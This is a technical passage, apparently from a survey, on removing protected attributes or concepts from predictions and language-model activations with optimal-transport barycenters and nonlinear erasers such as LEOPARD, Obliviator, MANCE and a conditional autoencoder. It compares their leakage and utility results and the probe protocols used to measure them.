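In the two-unit example, this method leaves the first unit unchanged and changes the second to $(x_2-0.8x_1)/0.6$ in one class and $(x_2+0.8x_1)/0.6$ in the other. Both classes become standard Gaussians, so erasure is complete. The edit cost is 0.8, compared with 0.4 for transport to the barycenter.

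On the Broward County data, logistic regressions and random forests trained on the repaired features predicted nearly the same distribution of risk for every race, and accuracy fell only slightly. Seven repaired features were enough to match proprietary risk scores. Each step of the repair requires a model of one feature given all the earlier ones. This is realistic for seven features, but for an activation vector the last model would have to condition on thousands of entries.

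### Moving predictions to their barycenter

If only one prediction has to satisfy parity, it is enough to transport that prediction. Let $f(x,z)$ be the best prediction of an outcome $Y$ for a person with features $x$ in group $z$, and let $\nu_z$ be the distribution of these predictions within the group. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, prove that if every $\nu_z$ has a density, then

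$$\min_{g\perp Z}\mathbb{E}\,(f-g)^2=\min_\nu\sum_z p_z\,W_2(\nu_z,\nu)^2 .$$

This is the barycenter bound with predictions in place of activations. The best fair prediction averages the predictions at the same rank in every group:

$$g^*(x,z)=\sum_{z'}p_{z'}\,Q_{z'}\bigl(F_z(f(x,z))\bigr).$$

Here $F_z$ gives the rank of a prediction within group $z$, and $Q_{z'}$ gives the prediction at that rank in group $z'$.

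The paper illustrates the formula with salaries. Suppose 20% of candidates belong to a minority. A minority candidate has a market salary of $40,000, and a majority candidate of the same rank has one of $50,000. The fair salary for both is $0.2\cdot 40{,}000+0.8\cdot 50{,}000=48{,}000$ dollars. The minority candidate gains $8,000 and the majority candidate loses $2,000, but there are four times as many majority candidates, so the average salary stays the same.

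*Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (2020) independently reached a similar result that also covers vector-valued outcomes. If the outcome is the activation itself, $f(x,z)=x$ and the theorem becomes the bound for erasers.

In practice, the algorithm replaces each quantity in the formula with an estimate:

1. Train any regression model on data with known outcomes.
2. Run the model on further records from each group, whose outcomes can be unknown. Add a tiny amount of random noise to the predictions to break ties, split each group's predictions into two halves, and sort them.
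3. For a new person, find the rank of their prediction in the first half of their own group.
4. Look up the value at that rank in the second half of every group, and average these values, weighted by the group frequencies.

Chzhen and colleagues measure disparity by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, which determines how well a single threshold on the prediction can identify the group. They prove that the expected KS distance after the repair is at most $6/\sqrt{n+1}$, where $n$ is the number of records from the smaller group in step 2. About 14,400 records per group are therefore enough to keep the expected distance at or below 0.05, for any regression model and any number of features.

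The method was tested on five datasets, each split at random 30 times. The table shows the random forest results, with mean squared error in each dataset's own units.

| Outcome and protected attribute | Error before | Error after | KS before | KS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime rate of a community, race | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Law school grades, race | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
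| Grades in a national youth survey, race | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Final grades in two Portuguese schools, gender | 3.59 | 4.18 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| First-semester university grades, gender | 1.31 | 1.49 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

If the groups are equally common, the best threshold identifies the group correctly 72.5% of the time at a KS distance of 0.45 and 54% of the time at 0.08. The prediction error rose by between 14% and 65%. In most tests, the method's KS distance was at most half that of the fairest competing method, but its prediction error was up to 30% higher than that of the most accurate one.

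The theorem helps explain the increase in error. In the crime data, the two groups of communities are almost equal in number and have average crime rates of 0.35 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Equalising those averages alone should add about $\tfrac14\cdot 0.22^2\approx 0.012$ to the error. The error of the three regression models rose by 0.008 to 0.013, so most of the increase here comes from the difference in means.

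### Repairing whole representations

The fairness experiments most similar to erasing a concept from activations are those that repair all the features together. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (Xu and Strohmer, 2022) uses affine maps to give every group the same mean and covariance. The maps and the target covariance are the same as in QLEACE.

They also transport the outcomes used for training. If the outcomes still differ between groups, a model with access to the attribute can relearn the difference even from perfectly repaired features.

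The table summarises these experiments and those in their 2025 paper on feature unlearning.

| Year and data | Number of features | What the transport moves | Leakage measure | Utility measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, Adult Income and COMPAS (criminal records) | 16 and 7 | Features and outcomes | Ratio of positive prediction rates | AUROC |
| 2022, law school | 9 | Features and outcomes | KS and Wasserstein distances between predictions | Prediction error |
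| 2022, crime | 97, or 87 with 11 outcomes | Features and outcomes | Same, but only Wasserstein for 11 outcomes | Prediction error |
| 2025, Adult Income, COMPAS, bank marketing and CelebA (faces) | 16, 8, 51 and 512 | Final score only | Gap in average prediction | Accuracy and AUROC |
| 2025, CelebA images | All pixels | Images | None | Visual inspection |

In the 2022 classification tests, the repair brought the positive prediction rates close to parity while AUROC stayed relatively high. On the law school and crime data, it did about as well as the exact transport of predictions by Chzhen and colleagues. It was also much faster, taking 0.8 seconds instead of 6,381 for a linear regression on the law school data. Xu and Strohmer suggest the exact method sometimes does worse because it overfits the training data. In a test on the crime data with 87 features and 11 outcomes, leaving out race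 removed almost none of the disparity.

None of these tests involves training a probe on the repaired features, so they do not show how well a probe could still recover the attribute. The paper states that methods that use only means and covariances, such as principal component analysis and k-means clustering, cannot recover it. This is true of principal component analysis but not of k-means, which depends on the whole distribution. Suppose one group has the value −0.5 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2, and the other group is its mirror image. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, but k-means with four clusters can separate them perfectly.

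In the 2025 paper's comparison, the barycenter method transports only the final score, so the transport is one-dimensional. This is true even in the CelebA test, which looks closest to a test on activations. The task there is to predict from 512 numbers per photograph whether a person is smiling, without the prediction depending on gender. Xu and Strohmer compare the barycenter method with their own, which penalises the mutual information between the prediction and the attribute during training. Their method gave the best trade-off on Adult Income and COMPAS, and came slightly behind the barycenter method on the bank and CelebA data.

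The leakage measure in these tests is also weak because it compares only the average predicted probability in each group. If the predicted probability were 0.5 for every woman, 0 for half the men and 1 for the other half, the two averages would be equal, but the predicted probability would still reveal everyone's gender.

A separate experiment transports the images themselves. A neural network learns a map from one group to the other, for example from smiling to non-smiling faces, and the edited image is the average of the original and its transported version. In the published examples, the attribute is less visible, while pose and lighting are largely unchanged. The examples show transport in only one direction, but testing for leakage would require edited images from both groups and a probe trained to tell them apart. The paper also notes that squared pixel distance matches human perception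 of faces poorly.

More recent work compares ways of computing the barycenter for tabular data. Montesuma and colleagues test two versions of the repair, one transporting only the features and the other transporting features and outcomes jointly. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) trains a logistic regression on data repaired by several solvers. Solvers that work directly with the sample points came closer to parity than neural solvers but lost accuracy. The neural solvers preserved accuracy, but the gap they left between the groups was large enough to affect even a linear model's predictions.

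### New records and several attributes

A repair fitted on one sample also has to work on new records. In *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024) consider the case where only a small part of a large archive is available for designing the repair. They compute the transport between interpolated points instead of the sample points, so that the plan also covers new values and needs fewer points. In tests on simulated data and Adult Income, the plan repaired large amounts of data not used to design it. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) likewise combines transport to the barycenter with interpolation.

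Langbridge and colleagues' method requires new records to have group labels and follow the same distribution as the design sample. The interpolated points must also cover the space, which is feasible for a few features at a time but not for thousands.

Their definition of fairness is conditional, requiring the features to be independent of the protected attribute among people who share a value of some unprotected attribute. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) also uses a separate barycenter for each value of a further variable. In concept erasure, a conditional repair could remove gender within each profession and leave profession fully readable. But in the earlier example where 90% of the women are nurses and 90% of the men are doctors, a probe could still guess gender from profession with 90% accuracy.

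The simplest way to handle several protected attributes is to treat every combination as its own group. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* does this for gender and race on Adult Income. Repairing both together lost about as much utility as the worse of the two single-attribute repairs. This works as long as every combination has enough people, but five yes-or-no attributes already give 32 groups.

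*EquiPy* (2025), a software package for repairing predictions, handles the attributes one after another. This works because barycenters on a line can be computed in stages. Averaging the quantiles of men and women within each racial group, then averaging the results across racial groups, gives the same barycenter as averaging all the groups at once.

The first stage has to work within racial groups. Suppose the four combinations of gender and race are equally common, and white women and non-white men score 1 while everyone else scores 0. The score is independent of gender and of race, so repairing each attribute over the whole population changes nothing. Yet anyone who knows a person's gender can deduce their race from the score. In higher dimensions, staged barycenters can still erase the combination completely, but they generally require larger edits than the joint barycenter.

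### Using the protected attribute at decision time

All these repairs apply a different map to each group, so using them requires knowing the group of every new person. In their 2022 paper, Xu and Strohmer object that repairing predictions keeps the attribute attached to each record until the last step, where it can leak or attract attackers. The problem grows when organisations share predictions, because an organisation that combines another's repaired predictions with other data needs the attribute again to repair its own output.

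Fairness researchers have proposed repairing the data before training. Whoever holds the data can apply the map once and delete the attribute, and later users can train any model without it. Applying the map still requires the attribute, including for new records. The 2025 comparison lists quantile repair as a method that needs the attribute only in training, but this is possible only if new records stay unrepaired, in which case parity isn't guaranteed for them.

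A second answer is to define the groups by another variable. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* mentions the Texas rule that admitted the top tenth of every high school class to the state university. The rule uses the school, which is correlated with race, instead of race. A repair based on schools makes the data independent of the school but can leave differences between races within a school.

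The legal objection is harder to answer. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, an employer discarded firefighters' promotion exam results because they had a disparate impact, and the US Supreme Court found that this discriminated against the majority group. The paper calls this a circularity that any repair has to address, because correcting a disparity by group can itself count as unequal treatment. Divol and Gaucher's predictor avoids using the attribute directly, but in general it loses accuracy and changes the ranking within groups.

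Needing the attribute label is mainly a problem when a language model is deployed, because the label is usually missing then. It matters much less when a researcher studies a model on a labelled dataset.

### What carries over to activations

The barycenter of a single score is easy to estimate, but for whole activation vectors the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with dimension. Repairing a score can also keep the best-qualified members of each group at the top because scores have a natural order, whereas the optimal map has to match activation vectors with thousands of entries by distance alone.

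Parity is also a much weaker requirement than complete erasure. Repairing a model's final score leaves its activations unchanged, so a probe can still predict the protected attribute from them just as accurately. Even the repaired score can reveal the attribute when combined with other outputs.

The reverse implication does hold. If an edited activation is independent of the concept, so is every prediction computed from it alone. The regression theorem therefore sets a minimum price for complete erasure in any number of dimensions. Compared with the best predictor that uses the original activation and the label, any predictor trained on completely erased activations must have a mean squared error that is higher by at least

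$$\min_\nu\sum_z p_z\,W_2(\nu_z,\nu)^2 ,$$

where $\nu_z$ is again the distribution of the best predictions in class $z$. Given a good predictor, one can estimate this minimum by sorting its scores, without computing any transport between activations.

For two classes, the minimum increase in error is at least $p_0p_1$ times the squared difference between the average outcomes. This bound can be computed without a predictor, and in the crime data it is 0.012 for any representation. If an eraser raises the error of the best predictor by less than this, the erasure is incomplete, even if every probe has failed to find the concept.

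## How nonlinear erasers perform against nonlinear probes

The strongest recent erasers train a map instead of computing a barycenter. They train it until probes can no longer detect the concept, or until a statistical measure of the remaining class difference is close to zero. Their results are the best evidence on how much utility is lost when erasure is nearly complete.

### Two kernel measures

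Three of the four methods below rely on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two activations are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical activations and close to 0 for activations much further apart than the bandwidth $\sigma$.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions by comparing similarity within them to similarity between them. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from $Q$, then

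$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')+\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y).$$

With a Gaussian kernel, this is zero only if $P$ and $Q$ are the same. We can estimate it just by averaging over pairs of samples, without searching for a coupling.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures dependence between two variables. It needs a second kernel $l$ for the labels, for example 1 if two labels are equal and 0 otherwise. For three independent inputs with activations $X,X',X''$ and labels $Z,Z',Z''$,

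$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[k(X,X')\,l(Z,Z')\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')\;\mathbb{E}\,l(Z,Z')-2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[k(X,X')\,l(Z,Z'')\bigr].$$

Akbari and colleagues explain HSIC through witness functions, which are pairs of smooth functions, one of the activation and one of the label, chosen to make their covariance as large as possible. HSIC is the sum of the squares of these covariances, and with suitable kernels it is zero only when the activation and the label are independent.

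For a concept with two values, the two measures are really one. Expanding the definition with the label kernel above gives

$$\mathrm{HSIC}=2\,p_0^2\,p_1^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P_0,P_1).$$

Both measures barely change with the distance between the classes once it is well beyond $\sigma$. For two points at distance $D$, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is $2-2e^{-D^2/2\sigma^2}$, which never exceeds 2, while $W_2^2$ is $D^2$. A small value doesn't guarantee low leakage either. With $\sigma=1$, the points 0.9 and 1.1 have an $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ of 0.04, although a probe separates them perfectly.

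High dimensions dilute these measures much as they dilute sliced distances. In the earlier example, two units have a correlation of 0.8 in one class and −0.8 in the other, and the best probe is right 79.5% of the time. If we add 510 independent standard Gaussian entries and set $\sigma^2$ to the mean squared distance between activations, a common rule of thumb, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is about $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$. That is a third of the chance variation in an estimate from a balanced batch of 16,384.

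### LEOPARD: a projection that makes the classes match

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* introduced LEOPARD, which searches for a subspace where the classes have the same distribution. It learns a matrix $U$ with $r$ columns, applies $P=UU^\top$ to every activation, and minimises the MMD between the projected classes. A penalty keeps the columns of $U$ close to perpendicular and of length 1, and a final step replaces $P$ with the nearest exact projection. The best version applies LEACE first, because minimising MMD alone removed strong linear signals poorly.

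The table shows the results of erasing gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies. The gender figures are the accuracy of a nonlinear probe, and always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5%.

| Eraser | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |

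LEOPARD did worse at erasing dialect from tweets. When it kept 15 dimensions, a probe predicted dialect with 57.2% accuracy and sentiment with 70.2%, compared with 53.7% and 73.9% after erasure with either FaRM or KRaM. The paper attributes this to the limits of linear projections when a network encodes a concept nonlinearly.

The disk and the ring have different projections onto every line through the origin, so the only projection that erases the class sends every point to the origin. Its transport cost is 2.25, almost five times the barycenter's 11/24.

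An orthogonal projection preserves the distance between two points only when their difference lies in the kept subspace. It shortens all other distances, so the paper's claim that it preserves pairwise distances does not hold in general. When word embeddings were projected onto 125 dimensions, each word kept 76% of its original neighbours on average. A word's neighbours here are the half of the vocabulary nearest to it, so chance would give 50%.

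### Obliviator: removing dependence in rounds

Akbari and colleagues built Obliviator, which alternates two steps. In the first, a small neural network transforms the activations to lower their HSIC with the concept while keeping their HSIC high with both the original activations and the network's own input. In the supervised variant, the objective also rewards HSIC with labels for another task.

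The second step looks for functions of the network's output that covary strongly with the information worth keeping and have zero covariance with every witness function of the concept. The values of the best such functions become the input to the next round. A single network trained on the first step alone plateaued well short of full erasure, even with four hidden layers.

In every test, probe accuracy on Obliviator's output fell close to that of always guessing the majority class. The table shows how far above that level probe accuracy remained with the best competing eraser.

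| Concept, and task to preserve | BERT fine-tuned on the task, task labels used | Original BERT, no task labels |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect of tweets, whether a tweet mentions another user | 12 points | 12 points |
| Dialect of tweets, sentiment | 13 points | 9 points |
| Gender in biographies, profession | 14 points | 8 points |

Akbari and colleagues also varied how strongly dialect and sentiment were correlated, using embeddings from a smaller model called DeepMoji. With no correlation, lowering the dialect probe's accuracy to 55% reduced sentiment accuracy only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%.

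They say the skewed sample biased their estimate of HSIC, but some accuracy would be lost even with a perfect estimate. By the argument about nurses and doctors, no classifier can be more than 70% accurate on data with that skew after complete erasure.

### MANCE: short steps near natural activations

Avitan and colleagues assume that activations from natural inputs lie near a curved, low-dimensional surface. Their "manifold constraint hypothesis" is that, among edits that remove a concept equally well, those that stay on this surface do less damage to other concepts.

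Their method, MANCE, trains a probe for the concept and then edits each activation $x$ in three steps:

1. Find the nearest unedited activations and compute the main directions in which they vary. These approximate the surface near $x$.
2. Take the direction in which the probe's prediction changes fastest, keep only the part that lies along the surface, and give more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more. Call the result, scaled to length 1, $u$.
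3. Replace $x$ with $x-\lambda\,(x\cdot u)\,u$, choosing $\lambda$ so that $x$ moves at most a tenth of its mean distance to those neighbours.

The method runs 60 rounds and retrains the probe every eight. The full version, MANCE++, applies LEACE and covariance matching beforehand.

The tests cover 119 settings, of which 39 pair 13 language models with three concepts and 80 use image embeddings of faces. For each method, Avitan and colleagues set a limit on how much accuracy a control task could lose and reported the least leakage within that limit. The table gives the language results in percentage points above the majority guess. The counts show how many settings had leakage at the majority-guess level, out of those where the method stayed within the limit.

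| Method | Leakage, loss up to 1 point | At chance | Leakage, loss up to 3 points | At chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE alone | 5.3 | 13 of 35 | 2.0 | 20 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 32 of 37 |
| MANCE++ without the surface constraint | 5.7 | 7 of 20 | 9.8 | 11 of 30 |

In another table in the same paper, Obliviator is within budget in only 13 of the 39 settings at these two limits, so its row is uncertain.

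The last row is the main evidence for the hypothesis, but besides changing the direction of the edit, the unconstrained version drops the limit on distance and gives every activation the same $\lambda$, the average from MANCE++. Suppose two activations may each move 1 unit and have components of 10 and 0.1 along $u$. Their values of $\lambda$ are then 0.1 and 10. The average, about 5, would move the first one 50 units. The unconstrained version may therefore do more damage simply because some of its steps are too long.

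The pattern across concepts doesn't fit the explanation well either. Avitan and colleagues expect the constraint to help less when the surface has more dimensions, and they estimate 34 to 53 dimensions for sycophancy data and 365 to 461 for gender data. But MANCE++ made its largest gains on gender, while LEACE and covariance matching had already removed nearly all readable information about sycophancy.

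On faces, the results depended on which attributes had to be preserved. Within a 3-point budget, MANCE++ reached chance for 39 of 40 attributes when the controls were the five attributes least correlated with the target, and for 28 when they were the five most correlated. With the most correlated controls, the probe for "male" stayed 37 points above the majority guess. One of those controls was "wearing lipstick", whose correlation with "male" is 0.80 in absolute value, so no eraser could have removed one and fully kept the other.

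### A conditional autoencoder

Simai and colleagues compress each activation into a code of 512 numbers, which serves as the erased representation. A decoder tries to reconstruct the original activation from the code and the concept label, so the code doesn't need to contain the label. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between code and label.

If reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the label, the code keeps as much information as the upper bound allows. The theory assumes that each activation is a one-to-one function of the concept and other content independent of it. In a synthetic test that broke this independence, a nonlinear probe still performed at chance on the code. The code lost information about the one content variable tied to the concept but kept almost all information about the other two.

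Simai and colleagues compared their method with Obliviator on the biographies:

| Model | Gender accuracy | Profession, autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator's two variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56% and 61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56% to 65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | 76% | 50% to 70% |
| LLaMA 1B | about 63% | about 81% | 66% to 74% |

The autoencoder used no profession labels, yet it beat even the variant that used them. Simai and colleagues attribute the gap to Obliviator's use of HSIC to preserve information. Rescaling a representation changes its HSIC with the original activations but not its information about them, so a high HSIC is an unreliable sign that the information has survived.

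On BERT, removing nearly all gender information lowered profession accuracy from about 80% to 74%, while earlier methods lost 15 to 30 points. It is unclear whether the 6-point loss is avoidable. If the activations encoded profession perfectly, the different mix of professions among women and men would still limit accuracy to about 86% after complete erasure. This estimate is based on the professions a classifier predicts for each gender.

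### Steering compared with affine transport

The decoder can also be used for steering, because encoding an activation and then decoding it with the other concept value gives a version of that activation in the other class.

Replacing hidden states this way ruined text generation. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose from 3.44 to 2,807, and encoding and decoding without changing the concept was similarly harmful. Simai and colleagues therefore kept the original state and added only the difference between the states decoded with and without the concept change. The table compares this edit with the mean-and-covariance map of Singh and colleagues. Each row matches the methods on how closely their text follows the prompt. The entries give toxicity, with perplexity in brackets.

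| Similarity to the prompt | Mean and covariance | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 (no edit) | 0.163 (3.44) | 0.163 (3.44) |
| About 0.35 | 0.078 (3.94) | 0.074 (3.81) |
| About 0.30 | 0.034 (5.28) | 0.037 (4.77) |
| About 0.26 | 0.018 (7.66) | 0.018 (6.86) |

Toxicity was about the same, and the autoencoder's text was more fluent. The autoencoder had a smaller advantage over a plain shift of the mean in a test on gender, where Simai and colleagues changed the gender of BERT embeddings and fed them to a profession classifier trained on unedited embeddings. Accuracy was 78.2% with both the autoencoder and the mean shift, but 74.0% after covariance matching.

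They also trained new probes to detect toxicity in the steered states. The probes reached 71.3% after the mean-and-covariance map, but 84.9% after the researchers inverted it, close to the 86.8% for unedited states. Full replacement by the decoder can't be inverted, and the probes reached 77.1% after it. The edit that produced readable text adds a correction to the original state, so it isn't an eraser.

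### How the four methods relate to transport

| Method | What training aims for | Output | Information on edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD | Equal class distributions | Original space | None reported |
| Obliviator | Independence from the concept | As many numbers as functions kept | None reported |
| MANCE++ | Failure of the current probe | Original space | A limit on each step |
| Autoencoder | Independence from the concept | 512 numbers, or the original space after decoding | Reconstruction error only |

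All four methods can edit new activations without their labels. LEOPARD, Obliviator and the autoencoder are designed to produce a common distribution, but not the nearest one, and MANCE++ is designed only to defeat a probe. None of the papers compares the size of its edits with the transport bound.

The comparison would be easy for LEOPARD, whose edit cost is the mean squared length of the part it removes. Adding back the overall mean of that part would lower the cost without adding leakage. MANCE limits how far an activation can move in each round, but over 60 rounds it could still move about six times its mean distance to its neighbours.

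Obliviator's output and the autoencoder's code lie in a different space from the activations, so their edit cost is undefined. The transport bound can still be used to test them. Suppose a decoder reconstructs the activations from the code alone. If the code is independent of the concept, so is the reconstruction, and encoding followed by decoding is a complete eraser in the original space. The mean squared reconstruction error therefore cannot be less than $V$, the cost of the barycenter eraser, so a smaller error would prove that the code still depends on the concept.

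The autoencoder could also imitate the barycenter eraser. Under the ideal conditions of the theory, each code decodes to one activation in each class. Moving both activations to their weighted mean would erase the concept completely, at a cost of $V$ if the pairs form an optimal coupling. But the training objective doesn't reward short distances between paired activations or rule out pairing positive reviews in one class with negative ones in the other. Simai and colleagues exclude such flips by assuming that the preserved content has no symmetry that would allow them.

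### Why failed probes do not prove independence

A probe can fail because the information is gone or because training did not find it. Akbari and colleagues saw the second kind of failure when they tested a network with four hidden layers as a one-step eraser. Neural probes were at chance on its output, but a support vector machine with a narrow kernel was right about 80% of the time. After Obliviator's second step reduced the dimension, the neural probes did about as well as the support vector machine. That step cannot have added the information, so the network's output must already have contained it.

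Probe failure also explains one of Avitan and colleagues' own results. On Gemma-3-12B, the gender probe scored 53.9% after LEACE, exactly the majority rate, but 60.6% after covariance matching removed two more directions. Covariance matching applies the same projection to every activation, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot add information about gender. The probe must therefore have failed to detect information that was still present after LEACE.

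A classifier's predictions for other tasks can also reveal leakage, as in the dialect experiment of Singh and colleagues. For each profession, one can measure the difference between how often a classifier predicts it for women and for men. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* reports the sum of these differences over the 28 professions, and Akbari and colleagues report their average. In a sample with equal numbers of women and men, someone who sees only the predicted profession can guess gender with an accuracy of one half plus a quarter of the sum.

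| Eraser, on BERT | Sum of differences | Gender guessed from predicted profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 64% |
| FaRM | 0.33 | 58% |
| KRaM | 0.28 | 57% |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 50 dimensions kept | 0.29 | 57% |
| Obliviator | 0.41 | 60% |

Chance differences in a test set of 100,000 biographies would account for less than 0.03 of each sum. The gender probe on LEOPARD's output scored only 0.6 points above the majority guess. Akbari and colleagues don't give the probe's accuracy at the stage where they measured the differences. If they measured them at the final stage, Obliviator's output was still far from independent of gender.

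Simai and colleagues directly tested whether the codes for tweets were independent of dialect. They computed the HSIC between codes and dialect labels, then shuffled the labels 500 times to see how large the HSIC gets by chance. They repeated this on 20 separate subsamples of each size. If the codes were independent of dialect, about one test in 20 would still reject independence.

| Tweets per subsample | Rejections, mention dataset | Rejections, sentiment dataset |
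|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The codes still depend on dialect, although HSIC fell at least 67-fold. Some probes detect this dependence better than others. On the mention dataset, a neural network predicted dialect with 52.9% accuracy and a nearest-neighbour classifier with 57.3%, compared with 50.1% for guessing.

The steering tests suggest that probes also missed information in the biographies. When the decoder gave every biography the same gender, a new probe predicted profession with 80% accuracy. The decoder had only the code as a source, so the code must contain at least that much information about profession. Yet probes applied directly to erased codes reached at most about 77%. Unless the steering test used a weaker HSIC penalty, those probes missed information about profession and may also have missed information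 about gender.

### Differences between test protocols

The papers also measure leakage in ways too different to support a single ranking.

| Paper | Probes for the concept | Which result it reports |
|---|---|---|
| *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* | Standard neural network from a software library | Average of five runs |
| Akbari and colleagues | Three neural networks and seven support vector machines, best score counts | Lowest curve of several runs |
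| Avitan and colleagues | One small neural network, at most 200 training steps | The round with the least leakage on the test data |
| Simai and colleagues | Three neural networks with five hidden layers, best score counts | The best of five training runs |

The same eraser looks worse against a stronger probe and better when only its best run or round is reported. Avitan and colleagues choose among up to 60 rounds using test scores, so some of their chance-level results may be due to luck.

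The datasets also differ. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* uses equal numbers of tweets in each dialect for its sentiment task, while 63% of the tweets in Simai and colleagues' version are in Standard American English. A probe accuracy of 60% would therefore mean substantial leakage in the first dataset and none in the second.

Obliviator gave opposite results in two studies. Akbari and colleagues found that it brought gender probes close to chance on all four language models they tested, using about 400,000 biographies. Avitan and colleagues fitted it on 7,200 examples per setting, and it did not bring gender probes to chance on any of their 13 models within a 5-point budget. On Mistral-7B, the probe remained 24.6 points above the majority guess.
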